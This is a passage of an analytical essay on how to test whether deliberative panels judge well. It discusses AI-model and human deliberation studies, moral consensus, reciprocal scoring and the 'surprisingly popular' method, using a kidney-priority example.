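*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) adapted the design for groups of three small AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the first study, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar, then discussed their estimates in short messages. The groups' answers had a squared error of 0.164 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of their members' first estimates. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of groups made of three copies of one model. Google's model alone was also more accurate than the mixed groups, so a process can improve on averaging and still do worse than its best member.

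In the second study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which had accepted half for oral presentation and rejected the rest. Discussion again brought the ratings closer to the conference's decisions than averaging did, although this time Anthropic's model alone did best.

The second result was checked against a weaker standard than the first. The number of disks in a jar is a fact, but the conference's decisions are opinions, and the researchers call them noisy. If human reviewers undervalue papers on unfashionable subjects, a group with the same prejudice will score higher than one that recognises a good unfashionable paper. The study shows that discussion helped models predict expert judgment, but not that it helped them judge papers well. Scoring the kidney panel against ten ethicists' judgments would have the same weakness. The researchers also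 couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the papers in training.

Another of their studies has a firmer standard, because the models forecast 44 results in the 2026 football World Cup before the matches were played. The mixed groups beat the average of independent forecasts and did about as well as a betting market.

These results concern one generation of small models, and other evidence seems to conflict with them. The October 2026 paper *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* apparently found what its title states. A health service that rehearses its panel's weekend with simulated members should therefore score the simulated and human panels separately, because a good score for one is little evidence about the other.

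### Whether the skill carries over

The kidney question combines facts with values. Suppose a panel decides how many points to deduct from a past drinker's priority using

$$D = wg + r,$$

where $g$ is how many fewer years a new kidney lasts in a past drinker, $w$ is the number of points each lost year should cost, and $r$ is the number of points for being responsible for the illness. Hospital records can settle $g$. They can't settle $w$ or $r$.

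Suppose members arrive believing that $g$ is 4 years, with $w = 1$ and $r = 2$, so they would deduct 6 points. Over the weekend they learn that $g$ is 1 year, and they also decide that responsibility shouldn't count, so $r$ falls to 0 and the deduction falls to 1 point. If the process has done well on questions with known answers, the organisers have good reason to trust the change in $g$, which accounts for three of the five points, but much less reason to trust the change in $r$, which accounts for the other two.

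Correcting the facts is still valuable, since the new deduction then follows from the members' own values and a true belief, but it doesn't guarantee a better verdict. If the right values were $w = 1$ and $r = 5$, the correct deduction would be 6 points. The members began with that deduction because their two errors cancelled out, so correcting only the factual error would move them away from the correct answer, to 3 points.

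The case for transfer is that good thinking uses some of the same abilities on every subject. People who notice contradictions, listen to objections and admit ignorance should do better on most questions, including moral ones. McAuliffe and McCullough (2019), in *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom*, stress the role of reasoning quality in moral judgments. They think this weakens the argument that moral disagreement undermines moral knowledge, since people who disagree may not reason equally well. Even if they are right, the skill that matters is moral reasoning, and a panel could estimate graft survival well without being good at it.

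One reason for doubt is that being good at reasoning problems with checkable answers doesn't seem to protect philosophers' moral judgments from order effects. Another comes from a nearly identical experiment on moral questions, run by several of the same researchers.

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019), 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver rated how acceptable certain actions were, from 0 to 10. In one scenario, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a rating. The questions had no known correct answers, so the researchers could measure agreement but not accuracy.

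Groups agreed more often when the members with the lowest and highest ratings were unsure and the member in between was confident. This middle member also had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues take this to mean that the middle member acted as a mediator. The group's average opinion became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and less extreme in 42.5%, so discussion had no consistent effect on extremity.

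The two kinds of discussion seem to have worked differently. In the estimation groups, discussion did better than taking the middle answer would have, while in the moral groups the middle answer had the most influence. Mediation helps three people agree, but it improves their judgment only if the person in the middle is closer to being right. A group containing an abolitionist, a slaveholder and a confident moderate who wanted slavery with some restrictions would probably have settled on the wrong answer. The evidence is limited, because people can mediate by giving good arguments, and two minutes of discussion is much less than two days.

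The organisers can test part of the transfer premise by asking questions that are gradually less like trivia. They might start with estimates from hospital records, move to forecasts of next year's donations, and then ask how donors reacted when another country changed its rules. If the process halves the error on the first kind of question but doesn't reduce it on the last, it would be unreasonable to expect it to help with questions about responsibility. If it reduces error throughout the series, the premise looks more plausible, though none of these questions is a moral one.

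A failure on these questions would be more informative. If members' estimates of how long former drinkers keep a transplanted kidney get further from the hospital records during the weekend, the briefing or the discussion misled them about something directly relevant to the verdict.

### Slavery and other settled cases

An organiser might try to avoid the transfer premise by testing the process on moral questions that almost everyone now thinks are settled, such as whether slavery was wrong. If the process concludes that it was, it has passed a test on a moral question.

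Raw opinion also matches the known answers. A poll of 1,000 people today would condemn slavery almost unanimously, leaving a panel little room to do better. It would be more useful to test whether the process would have improved people's judgments in 1780, when many educated people defended slavery, but nobody can recruit a panel from that time. A language model trained only on text from before then might serve as a rough substitute, though it would learn little from enslaved people, since few of them had the chance to publish anything.

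Choosing the cases also reintroduces circularity. Suppose the organisers test their process on slavery, votes for women and the decriminalisation of homosexuality. A process that always favoured the less restrictive option would score perfectly. It would then recommend ignoring past drinking, and the organisers would cite its perfect record. A critic who thinks modern societies have become too reluctant to hold people responsible could reply that the list leaves out every change she regards as a mistake. To add her examples, the organisers would have to decide whether she is right about them, which is the kind of question the process was meant to answer.

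Agreement on a moral question is also weaker evidence of truth than it seems. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) built a mathematical model of how opinions spread, which predicts that moral positions become more popular over time, among both liberals and conservatives, if they are better connected to arguments about harm and fairness. The model can explain why people come to agree on a view without assuming that the view is true. Someone who believes in moral truth can answer that harm and fairness are good reasons, so opinion is moving in the right direction. But both sides would expect the same trend, so the organisers can't use it to settle the disagreement.

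A more varied list would help a little. Adding compulsory sterilisation, which many educated reformers supported in the early twentieth century, could catch a process that follows whatever reformers want. The test is still most useful for rejecting processes. Nobody should trust a panel that approves of slavery after two days of thought, but a panel's condemnation of slavery gives little reason to prefer its view of past drinking to the poll's.

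### Scoring people against each other

If a question has no known answer, organisers can still reward careful answers by comparing different people's answers. The simplest method is to pay people whose answers match. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates the problem with a game in which two players score if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, paying kidney panellists to agree would encourage them to guess the majority view and keep any unusual knowledge to themselves.

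To try to fix this, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median forecast. If the other team is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the true one.

The method depends on people expecting effort from one another. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could write zero without research, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if the others know that at least one person always works hard, and if everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. They also recommend large teams that share information,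 so that the other team probably knows anything one member discovers. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%.

In a test of the method, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. A second competed to match the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group entered a prize draw that did not depend on accuracy. On a scale where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61).

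This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the experiment differed from the proposal. Participants predicted the forecasts of known experts rather than those of another team like their own, and they may have treated the experts' forecasts as a close substitute for the truth. The study was also a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

The main difficulty with moral questions is the assumption that careful people will reach the same answer. They may well agree about how long kidneys last but disagree about responsibility. A member who thinks past drinking is irrelevant, but expects the other panel to deduct five points for it, will earn more by writing "five". Her answer would be useful evidence of what another panel would conclude, and so perhaps of full-consideration opinion, but it would hide her own moral judgment. If both panels read the same slanted briefing, the scoring would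 also reward members for predicting the effects of the slant.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking people for their own answer and for the percentage of others they expect to give each answer. The method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, most people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. Philadelphia therefore wins the vote but gets a smaller share than predicted, so the method picks Harrisburg.

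Suppose the health service asks 100 people whether donated kidneys last as long in former heavy drinkers as in other patients:

| | Yes, they last as long | No, they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 35% | 65% |
| Prediction by those who say yes | 30% | 70% |
| Prediction by those who say no | 20% | 80% |
| Average prediction | 23.5% | 76.5% |
| Votes minus average prediction | +11.5 | −11.5 |

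Majority voting would choose "no", but "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer. Some of the people who said yes may know about research that the others haven't heard of.

Across 490 questions, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, compared with 14% fewer on a set of general-knowledge questions. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for questions such as artistic merit and legal disputes, but their test on art asked people to judge market prices, which anyone can check.

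People can manipulate the result by predicting a dishonestly low vote share for the answer they want to win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues recommend the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004. It rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share of the vote divided by its predicted share. In the example, people who said yes would score about 0.40 for their answer and those who said no about −0.16. In theory, honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest too. But an honest answer can still be ignorant or prejudiced, so on a moral question the serum could at most produce a more honest record of raw opinion. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty without an answer key, doesn't yet recommend using them in policy, because the evidence is sparse and people can't respond to incentives they don't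 understand.

The surprisingly popular method needs respondents to answer honestly. Enough of them must also have evidence that favours the right answer, and their predictions must reflect how the vote would go if each answer were true. Prelec and colleagues compare the real world, where 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, with a world where it is the capital and perhaps 90% would say so. People who are unsure which world they live in predict something between the two, so the real vote for Philadelphia falls short of their predictions.

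This picture is hard to apply to responsibility for illness. Many philosophers think basic moral truths could not have been different, so there may be no possible world in which responsibility matters less than it does here. Even if there is one, nobody knows whether people there would vote differently.

In the poll, 62% of respondents favoured lowering drinkers' priority. Suppose they had predicted that 75% would. The surprisingly popular answer would then be "no", the same as the panel's. Perhaps the 38% who said no knew something about transplants that the majority didn't. But people may also just overestimate how harsh their neighbours are, which would produce the same numbers whether or not past drinking should count. The health service could distinguish these explanations by asking the 38% why they said no. If many of them mention research on how long former drinkers keep a new kidney,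 the organisers can check it against hospital records. If most say that nobody should suffer for an addiction, the organisers can't check that against records, and the unexpected number of people who said no doesn't make them right.
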